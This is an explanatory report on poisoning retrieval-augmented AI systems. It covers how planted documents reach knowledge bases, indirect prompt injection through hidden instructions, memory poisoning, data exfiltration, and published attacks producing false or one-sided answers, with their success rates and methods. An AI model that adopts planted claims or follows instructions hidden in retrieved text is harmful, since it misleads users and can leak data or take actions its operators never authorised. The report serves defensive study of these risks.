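# Security risks of poisoned retrieval-augmented AI systems: false answers, slanted answers and compromised downstream systems

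## How retrieval-augmented systems work and how they are poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a software system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced RAG in 2020. A language model on its own has only its training data, which does not include a company's private contracts or last week's price change, and it often makes up plausible answers when it lacks information. RAG supplies the missing information from a knowledge base, which is the collection of documents, records or web pages that the system searches. Staff can update the knowledge base without retraining the model.

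Anyone who can plant or alter a document in the knowledge base may be able to change the system's answers. Security researchers call this RAG poisoning, and the planted or altered text is a poisoned document. The damage ranges from a customer getting a wrong figure to an assistant sending out confidential files. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on the security of these systems. Data poisoning was the largest topic, at 28.4% of the literature, while general defence frameworks made up 14.9%.

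### One question through a help desk assistant

Suppose a retailer's support staff use an AI assistant to answer their questions. One of them asks how many days a customer has to request a refund. The right answer is 30, which is stated in the middle of a policy document on the company's shared drive.

A retrieval-augmented system does most of its work before anyone asks it a question. Software splits every document into chunks, often about a paragraph long. Mu and colleagues explain that chunk size is a compromise, because a very large chunk buries its main point and a very small one separates sentences from the context that gives them meaning. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A database stores the vectors alongside the text.

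When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that ranks stored text by relevance, compares the question's vector *q* with each chunk's vector *d*. One common measure is cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The retriever keeps the *k* best matches, the "top k". Many systems add a reranker, a second model that re-orders these candidates more precisely before the final selection. The software then puts the selected chunks and the question into a single prompt, and the language model writes an answer from that prompt and what it learned in training.

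Two details of this process matter for security. First, a similarity score measures what a text is about, not who wrote it or whether it is true, so a forged refund policy can score as well as the real one. Second, the company's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks all reach the model as one stream of text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, treats this as basic to how models work. Its 2026 guidance states that a model does not distinguish instructions from data, according to a summary by the Taiwanese practitioner Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*.

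### What the attacker has to achieve

Once a poisoned text is in the knowledge base, it must meet two further conditions for the attack to work. Mu and colleagues set out these conditions, which the laboratory attack PoisonedRAG also used. The retrieval condition is that the text must resemble the target question closely enough to reach the top k. The generation condition is that the text, once in the prompt, must lead the model to the answer the attacker wants, even when the model's own knowledge supports a different one. Use of the poisoned claim in the answer is called adoption.

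Either condition can fail while the other holds. A forged policy might rank eleventh in a system that passes only five chunks to the model, so its wording makes no difference. Or it might rank first, but the model might still answer "30 days" because the genuine policy was also retrieved and looked more authoritative.

The generation condition is probably easier to meet for private facts than for public ones. A planted page claiming that Paris is in Spain contradicts a great deal of training data, but no training data covers the refund period of a mid-sized retailer. If a forged refund policy is the only relevant chunk in the prompt, the model has no other information to contradict it. Companies install RAG precisely to answer questions that the training data doesn't cover.

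### Ways in

The attacker needs to get text into a source the system reads, which is usually much easier than breaking into the company's servers. If an assistant searches the public web, publishing a page may be enough. If it copies a fixed set of trusted sites, the attacker can take over one of them. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Eric, 2026), an article on polluted knowledge bases, describes a less noticeable method, in which a domain changes hands but keeps the high trust score its previous owner earned.

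Inside a company, the shared drive is the obvious target. Its permissions are often broader than intended, and an outside collaborator may be able to edit an official policy. The ConfusedPilot demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot relied on documents in a shared workplace. Attackers need no permission to plant text through email, because an assistant that searches a mailbox also searches messages from strangers.

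Attackers can similarly plant text in an issue tracker, feedback form or support ticket, according to an OWASP description quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company. Almost anyone can write to these channels, but the employee who later opens the ticket through an assistant may have access to databases and source code. The assistant then acts with the employee's permissions and does things the attacker could not have done directly.

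Attackers can also use outside data feeds, because a supplier's new batch of records may enter the system without any check on its integrity or version. Insiders can add poisoned data without tricking anyone, and SC Media, a security trade publication, lists them among the sources of such data. Many assistants also save notes about their users between conversations. Attackers have targeted this memory too, and an instruction planted there works much like a poisoned document, since the assistant reads it again in later sessions.

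### False claims, one-sided claims and hidden instructions

Poisoned documents come in three kinds, and they call for different defences.

Some poisoned documents contain false claims, such as the forged policy that gives 180 days instead of 30. Comparing the claim with a reliable source would expose it, provided that somebody checks and the source has not also changed.

Some poisoned documents contain nothing false. A vendor might publish many accurate pages about the strengths of its own product and the faults of a rival's, so that the retriever returns five chunks that all favor the vendor's product. Fact-checking each chunk would find no error. The problem is the selection of facts, which only someone who knows what is missing would notice.

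The remaining kind contains instructions, which may be in text that a human reader would not see. If the model follows them as though its operator or user had given them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Mu and colleagues classify these separately from data poisoning, as "indirect attacks" delivered through outside data. The distinction makes sense for defenders because a filter that looks for commands may catch hidden instructions but will miss a forged refund period. But both attacks reach the model through the knowledge base, and one document can contain both a false claim and an instruction.

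All of these differ from poisoning training data, although the literature often uses the same word for both. Poisoning training data changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The attacker has to act before or during training, and the damage lasts until somebody retrains or replaces the model. RAG poisoning does not change the weights. It can take effect as soon as the system next indexes its documents, and in principle the owner can undo it by deleting one file.

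A system may keep retrieving a document after it has been deleted. Eric tested this with a made-up refund policy that had an approved version allowing 30 days and an unreviewed outside edit changing the figure to 180. He ran the test five times at each of four stages. After he revoked the bad version in the official record, but before the system rebuilt its searchable copy, all five queries still retrieved the 180-day text. After the rebuild, none did. The test used only one document and a simple word-matching retriever that returned a single chunk, so it can't show how often an attack would succeed. It does show a gap that an administrator could easily miss, because the management screen would list the poisoned version as gone while the model kept receiving it.

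Poisoning tends to last longer than an ordinary wrong answer. A model that invents a refund period today may get it right tomorrow, but the system can keep retrieving a poisoned document for every user who asks about the subject until someone removes it from everywhere the system searches.

### What the organisation loses

Security teams conventionally sort losses into integrity, availability and confidentiality, and systems that can act need a further heading for control over actions.

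Poisoning most directly harms the integrity of a system's output. Answers become false or slanted, a coding assistant proposes insecure code, or a security tool classifies an attack as harmless. Poisoning also reduces availability when a document causes the assistant to refuse a legitimate question or leave out information that the knowledge base contains. The user may mistakenly think the knowledge base lacks that information.

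The assistant can usually read private text that the attacker can't, and hidden instructions may lead the model to put that text where the attacker can collect it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the OWASP guidance, describes one way this happens, in which the program that displays the answer automatically fetches an outside resource named in it and the request carries the data out.

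An attacker's control over actions depends on what the organisation has connected to the model. The retailer's assistant can only inform a member of staff, who may notice that 180 days sounds odd. If the assistant could also issue refunds, the same poisoned document would lead it to make payments based on the false figure, with no member of staff to check them.

### Where OWASP places the problem

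Many security teams use OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* to set priorities. The 2026 edition, published in early August, draws on hundreds of security experts and thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP (2026). RAG poisoning has no entry of its own. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure (the leak of instructions that users were not supposed to see), vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

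A single poisoned document can fall under several of these entries, which Eric distinguishes by asking a different question about each. Data and model poisoning, number five, concerns how untrusted content enters and stays in the data that a system trusts. Vector and embedding weaknesses, number nine, concerns whether an attacker can manipulate similarity scores, filters or the separation between customers so that a malicious chunk is retrieved more easily. Prompt injection, number one, applies when the retrieved text is meant to redirect the model's task. The fifth and ninth entries overlap, because the ninth also covers pollution of the knowledge base and the fifth covers RAG documents as well as training data. They already overlapped in the previous edition, where OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined the risk as manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding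 data".

The consequences fall under further headings. Misinformation, ranked seventh, covers wrong answers that people rely on. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, covers models with more permissions than they need.

None of these ranks measures how often RAG poisoning happens. Invicti reports that the community vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. The incident data came from public vulnerability databases, which yielded 7,714 records, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. On incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent the problem and so fewer clear-cut cases reach the databases. That may be right, but the databases may also miss many cases because they mostly collect flaws in products and would seldom record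 a doctored policy on one company's drive.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. OWASP warns that in systems with tools "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The incidents include models that went wrong with no attacker involved, so they are evidence that bad answers do damage, but little evidence of how many bad answers came from poisoning.

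### From a planted document to a harmful act

An attempt to poison a RAG system does harm only if four steps succeed. The poisoned document must get into the knowledge base (entry), the retriever must return it for a relevant question (retrieval), and the model must use it (adoption). Finally, a downstream system, which can be a person, a program or another agent, must act on the output (effect).

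An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose the forged refund policy is already on the retailer's drive.

| Link | Invented rate | What remains each month |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about refunds | – | 200 |
| Retrieval of the forged policy | 60% | 120 |
| Adoption in the answer | half | 60 |
| Effect: staff pay a refund they should have refused | a fifth | 12 |

The calculation is 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 12 harmful acts a month, assuming the attacker has already planted the document. If only one in four attempts to plant such a document succeeded, the expected number would be 3 harmful acts a month per attempt.

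Tests of the same system could produce three different figures, all of them correct. A researcher who gives the forged policy directly to the model would report that the attack works 50% of the time. A researcher who runs the whole system and counts wrong answers would report 30%, or 60 of the 200 questions. This second figure is an attack success rate in the usual sense, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. The retailer's accountant would find a loss on 6% of questions.

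The last link can also change. If the retailer lets the assistant pay refunds automatically, the same attack leads to 60 harmful acts instead of 12. The number of harmful acts is also a poor measure of risk when a single success can do serious damage, as when one answer leaks a customer database.

Published studies tend to cover only part of the chain:

| Kind of study | Entry | Retrieval | Adoption | Effect |
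|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | assumed | usually measured | measured | rarely measured |
| User study | assumed | assumed | usually assumed | measured in readers' opinions or choices |
| Demonstration against a commercial product | shown in an account the researchers control | shown | shown | sometimes shown, without a rate |
| Observation of public use | seen as attempts | seldom visible | seldom visible | seldom visible |
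| Test of a defence | usually assumed | compared with and without the defence | compared with and without the defence | rarely measured |

Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study, an adoption rate from another and a guess about human behaviour gives a meaningful result only if each rate describes the cases that passed the previous step. In the retailer's example, the adoption rate of one half applies to questions for which that system had already retrieved the forged policy, possibly with the genuine policy also in the prompt. An adoption rate from a test in which the model saw only poisoned text would be the wrong number to use there, and probably too high.

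## Laboratory tests of false answers

Nearly all laboratory tests of false answers follow the same design. Researchers build a RAG system from a public set of questions and documents, plant poisoned documents in its knowledge base, and count how often the system gives a wrong answer that they chose beforehand. The tests therefore assume that an attacker can get documents into the knowledge base, and they don't measure what happens after the system gives the wrong answer.

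### Five planted texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set the pattern that most later work copies. They described poisoning as an optimisation problem, a search for the planted texts that make the largest possible share of chosen questions come out wrong. The attacker picks *M* target questions and a false answer *R*ᵢ for each question *Q*ᵢ, and may add *N* texts per question to the knowledge base *D*. If Γ stands for all the planted texts together, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

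(1/*M*) Σᵢ 1[ answer to *Q*ᵢ from the top *k* texts of *D* ∪ Γ = *R*ᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the system gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. An attacker who can't see the knowledge base or the language model can't compute the best Γ, so Zou and colleagues used an approximation. They gave each planted text two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to get the language model to adopt its claim.

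The tests covered two settings. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can use them to tune the text. This setting is realistic when a company uses a retriever that anyone can download.

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions, whose knowledge base holds 2.7 million Wikipedia passages; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million Wikipedia passages and questions that combine several facts; and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages from the web. They planted five texts per question and had the system pass the top five passages to the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across all eight models tested, including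 GPT-4 and the much smaller LLaMA-2, black-box success ranged from 88% to 99%. White-box access added little because the retriever already returned nearly all the black-box texts.

Simpler attacks did worse, and their failures confirm that a planted text has to meet both conditions. On Natural Questions, texts that matched the question but made no claim succeeded 3% of the time. False claims with nothing added to help retrieval succeeded 69% of the time, and planted instructions 62%. On HotpotQA, however, the plain false claims succeeded every time, because the retriever returned them without any added help.

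The attack's success of about 90% depends heavily on the arithmetic of the set-up. Five planted texts competed for five places, and on Natural Questions they took 96% of them. The model was answering from a prompt with almost no genuine evidence in it. Zou and colleagues also ran a test in which they fixed the number of poisoned texts among the five, and the black-box results look quite different at the low end:

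| Poisoned texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one poisoned text appeared alongside four others, the attack worked about half the time. When the system passed 50 passages to the model, about five of them poisoned, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering gave the false answer on 52% to 72% of questions, depending on the dataset. The famous figure therefore applies when an attacker can crowd out the genuine documents. On the retailer's shared drive, whether an attacker could do this would depend on how many passages about refunds come from the genuine policy and its copies.

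In the black-box setting, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An organisation that checks its assistant with a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

### From five texts to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that attackers can seldom outnumber the passages that support the correct answer. They took 50 Natural Questions queries, retrieved five passages for each from an unpoisoned system, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which passages supported the correct answer. For most queries, fewer than three did. Five planted texts would outnumber them, but planting that many takes more effort and is easier to notice.

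The CorruptRAG attack uses a single text per question. The text states the false answer and presents the correct one as out of date, to make the model give less weight to the genuine passages. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, but it is usually easy to find. A retailer's refund period, for example, is on its website.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of CorruptRAG on 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, with four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. When the researchers limited the rival attacks to one text as well, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 83% of the time and planted instructions succeeded 64% to 95% of the time. Retrieving more genuine evidence had made PoisonedRAG less effective, but CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead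 of five, because its planted text already explained that evidence away.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extended the idea. The attack uses a single document, a story in which invented events have overturned the old answer and several institutions endorse the new one. The researchers tested it on 100 questions from each of three datasets, using four open Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with PoisonedRAG, both versions of CorruptRAG, and AuthChain, an earlier one-document attack that builds a chain of evidence and cites an authority. ToxicRAG succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS MARCO. It had the highest success rate in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model and tied for the highest in the other.

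That lead is weaker than it sounds. Each rate comes from a single run of 100 questions, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks may have faced different questions. If the question sets were independent, two rates in this range would have to differ by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. ToxicRAG's leads ran from 0 to 11 points, and none was large enough for its own pair of rates. The twelve comparisons also aren't independent, because the four models tested on each dataset answered from the same poisoned index. A second experiment in the same paper gave 71% on Natural Questions where the main one gave 88%, even though both used the same model, retriever and number of passages. That difference is more than three times ToxicRAG's lead over its closest rival with that dataset and model.

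The knowledge bases were also tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages, against 2.7 million in the full collection, and added 100 poisoned ones. Nearly half the index was therefore poisoned, and the system retrieved poisoned passages for every question. The largest index, for MS MARCO, had 9,139 genuine passages, and the system retrieved poisoned ones for only 66% of questions. ToxicRAG succeeded 61–63% of the time on that dataset, so the model seems to have given the false answer nearly every time it received a poisoned passage. Most of the attack's failures on MS MARCO probably happened because the system didn't retrieve any poisoned passages.

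Attacks that more than one team has tested show how far the numbers travel. All the figures below are for one poisoned text among the passages that reach the model, or one planted per question:

| Attack | Zou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 44–54% | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | – | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | – | 85–97% | 55–77% |
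| AuthChain | – | – | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | – | – | 61–91% |

The success rate of the first version of CorruptRAG fell by tens of percentage points when Lu and colleagues ran it. They used smaller models and a language model as judge, which did not count a success if the unpoisoned system had already given the false answer. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so for now a success rate is best read as a result of the whole test, including the models and the scoring, rather than of the attack alone.

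### Documents cut up and questions reworded

The early tests assumed that a planted text enters the index whole and that users ask the target question in the exact words the attacker expected. Both assumptions help the attacker, and *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drops them. In a real system, a chunk boundary can split the poisoned text, leaving the part that matches the question in one chunk and the claim in another.

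Hu and colleagues built a system that divided text into chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and passed the best three chunks to the model. They had tuned both settings for accuracy, as a company would. The questions came from three collections, on the Harry Potter books, news articles and scanned documents. Under these conditions the earlier attacks were much less effective. AuthChain, the best of them, had a success rate of only 54% on the Harry Potter questions with Llama 3 8B. When users reworded the questions, the earlier attacks' success rates fell by a further 40–50%.

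Zou and colleagues had also tried rewording the questions, and their attack's success rate fell much less. In their black-box test, it fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The most likely reason is that they had planted five texts per question, so a reworded question could miss one or two and still retrieve the rest, whereas an attack with only one text fails if that text isn't retrieved.

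Hu and colleagues then built Confundo, an attack that withstands both conditions. They trained a small language model to write the poisoned texts, rewarding it for texts that still worked after a random cut and for several wordings of the question. Confundo succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions, compared with 54% for AuthChain, and its texts averaged about 31 words against AuthChain's 115. Rewording the questions reduced its success by 7%. Without the training for the document pipeline, its success with Llama 3 8B fell from 88% to 59%, not far above AuthChain's, so most of its advantage came from training for how real systems handle documents. Confundo needs no access to the system it attacks, and its success stayed between 86% and 92% across the models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

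Realistic conditions stop careless attacks more often than careful ones. A security team that tests its own system with PoisonedRAG and sees a low success rate therefore learns little about what a better-prepared attacker could do.

An attacker may not care which wrong answer the user gets. Hu and colleagues tested this too, counting a success when the answer left out the correct information and an automatic judge found invented content in it. Poisoning raised the share of such answers from 6% to 98% with one model and from 2% to 95% with another. This is an easier target than a specific false answer, and for a competitor or a vandal it may be enough. (Confundo can also slant opinions, which is a separate kind of harm.)

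Some of the Harry Potter questions, such as which house has the ball at a given moment in a match, only make sense alongside a passage. This probably favours the attacker, because the model has little other information to contradict a false claim. The same is true of a company's private facts, so these questions may represent an internal help desk better than trivia about famous people does.

A company that collects web pages indiscriminately could fill its own knowledge base with poisoned text, even if nobody is targeting it. Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners could use Confundo to spoil their pages for anyone who copies them without permission. They made a home page for a fictitious academic and hid poisoned text in its code, where human visitors would not see it. A RAG system could answer 40 questions about the person when built from the ordinary page, but only two when built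 from the poisoned page.

### What changes exposure and what changes success

Each of these studies changed a few settings at a time. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, ran every combination of seven choices, 432 in all:

- two datasets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO
- three retrievers
- two, three or five retrieved passages
- three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases
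- two chunk sizes
- two amounts of overlap between chunks
- two language models

The first retriever, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The second, a dense retriever, compares vectors. The third follows links between related documents in a graph.

They then fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each choice shifts the result on average, with the other choices held fixed. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. A dash means the choice's effect was not among the five largest they reported for that outcome.

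| Change in the system | Poisoned text retrieved | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | – |
| Three passages instead of two | +4.2 | – |
| Five passages instead of two | +9.2 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | +16.9 |
| Second database, clean | – | −4.4 |
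| Poison in the second database too | – | +6.2 |

The retriever, the dataset and the number of passages largely determine whether the language model sees poisoned text at all. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave false answers 16.9 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Because the language model plays no part in retrieval, this gap reflects only how often each model accepted the poisoned text it was shown. Almost all of the gap arose because gpt-oss-120b abstained 8.0 points less often and answered correctly 8.8 points less often.

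Counting abstentions separately from correct answers also changes how the retrievers compare. The graph retriever cut false answers by 14.3 points, but 7.8 of those points became abstentions and 6.5 became correct answers. The dense retriever cut false answers by 7.3 points, yet correct answers rose by 9.8 because the system also abstained less. An organisation that looked only at attack success would choose the graph retriever, though its staff might prefer the dense one for its larger gain in correct answers.

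Retrieving more passages gives a poisoned text more chances to be included, which explains the 9.2 points, but it can also bring in genuine passages that compete with the poisoned one. That may be why the number of passages is not among the five largest effects on false answers.

A second database with a clean copy of the same documents reduced false answers by 4.4 points. When the attacker poisoned both databases, the net result was 1.8 points worse than with one poisoned database. The clean copy helped partly because it contained every correct answer, and a company's second source will rarely be that complete.

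These averages leave out large interactions between factors. The combination of dataset and retriever had an average effect of 15.5 points on attack success, about as much as the choice of language model. The stronger retrievers helped a good deal on MS MARCO but much less on HotpotQA, where nearly every question retrieved poison once the system passed five passages to the language model. An organisation can't assume that a retriever that resisted poison in a published test will also resist it on the organisation's own documents.

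The retriever results also depend on the attack. Pereira and colleagues wrote their poisoned passages to share many words with the question, and BM25 ranks such passages highly. But dense retrievers readily retrieved the PoisonedRAG texts. *KEPo* (2026) describes an attack specific to graph retrieval, which links a false claim to genuine entries in the graph so that the system retrieves them together. This attack outperformed PoisonedRAG against LightRAG, a graph-based system.

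Chunking made almost no difference in the 432 configurations Pereira and colleagues tested. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' results, because Pereira and colleagues compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, and the passages in HotpotQA and MS MARCO are short enough that such chunks would rarely cut one. Cuts are common with longer documents and chunks of 128 tokens, the smaller size that Hu and colleagues found most accurate on their own data.

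### Models released in 2026

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG, Confundo and the 432-configuration study all used models from 2025 or earlier, and some tests used much older ones. *GuardRAG*, a paper on a defence, appeared in October 2026 and includes results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

The best evidence on newer models comes from poisoned images. *Vis-Poison* (2026) covers systems that retrieve pictures from collections of about 30,000 and answer questions from them. End-to-end attack success ranged from 41% to 63% with GPT-5.4, from 41% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 43% to 65% with Kimi-K2.6. These rates are well below the 90% of the early text attacks, but the tasks differ, so comparing the rates reveals little about whether models have improved. All three models adopted the false answer often, and at similar rates.

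Poisoned images had more influence on questions that the model could not reliably answer from its training. This supports the suspicion that private facts are easier to falsify than public ones. It also suggests that better models would help less with private facts. A newer model may have enough general knowledge to reject a false claim about a film's composer, but it has no more basis than an older one for rejecting a forged refund period.

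### Reading an attack success rate

An attack success rate covers only the questions the attacker chose to target. When Zou and colleagues report 97%, they mean 97% of the questions for which they had planted texts. Suppose the retailer's help desk handles 5,000 questions a month, 200 of them about refunds. A 97% success rate on refund questions would produce 194 false answers, under 4% of the total. Those answers could still be costly if refunds account for much of the money at stake, but the published rate can't serve as an estimate of how often a poisoned assistant is wrong.

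The success rate also overstates how many correct answers the attack turns into wrong ones. Without poison, the system in Zou and colleagues' Natural Questions test answered 70 of the 100 questions correctly. If poisoning made 97 answers match the attacker's choice, it replaced between 67 and 70 correct answers. The remaining successes replaced one wrong answer with another.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues, like many after them, counted any response in which the text of the false answer appeared. One GPT-4 response mentioned the false answer, described it as true only in an alternate universe, and then gave the correct one. This counted as a success. When the researchers read the responses and judged them by hand, GPT-4's rate in that test fell from 97% to 92%, although PaLM 2's rose by a point. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues,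 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the response must contain the false answer and not the correct one. This rule suits a user who would notice two conflicting answers. A program that extracts the first figure from a response might do as much damage whether or not the correct answer also appears.

Tests on benchmark questions overstate the risk to an organisation in some ways and understate it in others. Most benchmark questions have one short answer, and their false answers are generated by a language model without needing to convince staff. A real attacker has to choose a plausible figure. Small indexes, exact wording and whole documents also make the attack look more effective. But the model may already have learned many benchmark facts, and genuine passages usually compete with the poisoned ones, whereas a company's private facts may have neither protection.

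A company would have to test its own assistant to find out how often poisoned documents make it give false answers. The test should use the company's own documents, chunk size, retriever and model, and questions in the words its staff actually use. It would also need a strong attack, and should record abstentions and correct answers as well as false ones. The most useful questions are those where a wrong answer would lead to a payment, a disclosure or a change that is hard to reverse.

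## Laboratory and user studies of slanted answers

A slanted answer leans towards one side of a question on which informed people disagree. Suppose a manager at the retailer asks the assistant whether the company should change its payment provider. No document holds the correct answer, so the assistant can only weigh the arguments it retrieves. An attacker who controls which arguments it retrieves can influence its recommendation.

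Researchers can't measure slant by counting wrong answers, so they usually classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, then compare the results with and without planted documents. For three of the attacks, the researchers, most of them from one group at Wuhan University, also measured how the slanted answers affected people's opinions.

### Why fact-checking misses slant

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, had a language model write 588 documents for planting, using material from ProCon.org, a website that sets out the arguments on both sides of public controversies. Two people checked 252 of the documents. They judged every one clearly one-sided and found that its sources supported every verifiable claim, so a fact-checker would have no reason to remove it.

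An automatic checker may even rate the attacker's text as better supported than genuine text. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, ran planted and genuine passages through WikiCheck, which compares sentences with Wikipedia. Among the sentences it could judge, WikiCheck found support for 73% to 79% in planted passages and 63% in genuine ones. But it couldn't judge about 70% of the sentences of either kind, and it rejected more than a fifth of the remaining planted ones. The evidence that planted passages are factually correct is therefore stronger for the documents Yang and colleagues used than for Wu and Saxena's passages.

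Defences based on voting are also much less effective against slanted documents. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and builds a final answer from the keywords that recur. In its developers' tests, about 5% of attacks on factual questions succeeded. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it against slanted documents and found that 40% to 47% of the attacks still worked. Voting can remove a forged refund period because it is a single figure that other passages contradict, but a slanted passage contains many loaded terms, and some of them remain after the vote.

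Slant is hard to define because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Wu and Saxena avoid this problem by measuring how far an attack moves the system's answer from its earlier one. By that definition, an attack that makes a lopsided answer more balanced also counts as biasing it.

Some questions that look contested are largely settled, such as whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, which is one of Wu and Saxena's examples. The ordinary answer cites extensive trials, while the slanted one emphasizes reports of fatigue and possible long-term effects, which brings it close to a false answer. Wu and Saxena expect their attack to work less well where the evidence is strong, because fewer accurate passages support the opposing view.

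### Moving one side of a debate up the ranking

The FlippedRAG attacker can ask the system any number of questions and edit a few of its documents, but can't see the retriever or the language model. In a pilot test, Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT with web search would reproduce its retrieved passages when asked. They obtained passages from their own test system in the same way and used them to train an imitation of its retriever. They then used the imitation to find short additions that would raise a document's rank. The chosen documents already argued for the attacker's side, so the attack mostly changed which existing arguments reached the model.

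The tests used 30 ProCon topics, a knowledge base of about 500,000 documents and three open models. The system passed three passages to the model, and the attacker altered between three and ten documents. Another language model scored each answer 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting. Depending on the model, the retriever and the attacker's aim, 30% to 57% of answers moved towards the attacker's side. The average score moved by about 0.46 points.

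Chance accounts for only a small part of these changes in stance. When Chen and colleagues asked an unpoisoned system the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of answers changed in stance. The attack was weakest against Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the newest retriever tested, where 30% to 40% of answers changed.

PoisonedRAG, adapted to slant opinions, did about as well as FlippedRAG. It moved 57% of answers when the aim was support and 67% when the aim was opposition, compared with 63% and 53% for FlippedRAG. FlippedRAG was harder to detect. At one setting, a spam detector flagged 9% of its documents, compared with 89% of PoisonedRAG's and 2% of unaltered ones. As in PoisonedRAG's false-answer attacks, there were enough altered documents to fill the prompt, since three could take all three places.

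Topic-FlipRAG, a 2025 attack from largely the same group, targets a set of related questions. According to Wu and Saxena, the attacker rewrites documents already in the knowledge base, using small substitutions and added phrases to introduce a stance, and then adds text that raises their rank for the whole set of questions. This requires write access and some knowledge of the subject. The study used a language model to rate stance on a seven-point scale, and its user experiments found a significant effect on opinion.

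A later test gives an idea of Topic-FlipRAG's reach. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*, gave it ten documents per topic and asked an average of 146 questions around each topic. It moved 13% of answers when the aim was support and 20% when the aim was opposition. (Their main results table has lower figures, 9% and 13%, but the study's own efficiency index matches the higher ones.)

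### Adding true passages from outside

In Wu and Saxena's attack, the attacker publishes new passages on the open web and waits for the system to collect them. The attacker has no write access to the knowledge base and can't see it, the retriever or the model. The attacker also doesn't need to understand the subject, and can use a calculation to find the most one-sided text.

The calculation starts with several passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints. An encoder turns each into a vector. Since the topic is constant, the direction in which the vectors differ most should reflect stance. If **X** is the matrix of these vectors, that direction is the unit vector *u* that maximises Var(**X***u*). A passage *d* with vector *E*(*d*) then has the polarization score

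PS(*d*) = *u*ᵀ*E*(*d*)

and the size of the slant is the change in the answer's score after the attack. On 350 passages, these scores put the passages in nearly the same order as GPT-5.2 did when it rated their stance (a rank correlation of 0.91). The method works without labelled examples, but the units have no everyday meaning, and on some questions the largest difference between passages might be something other than stance.

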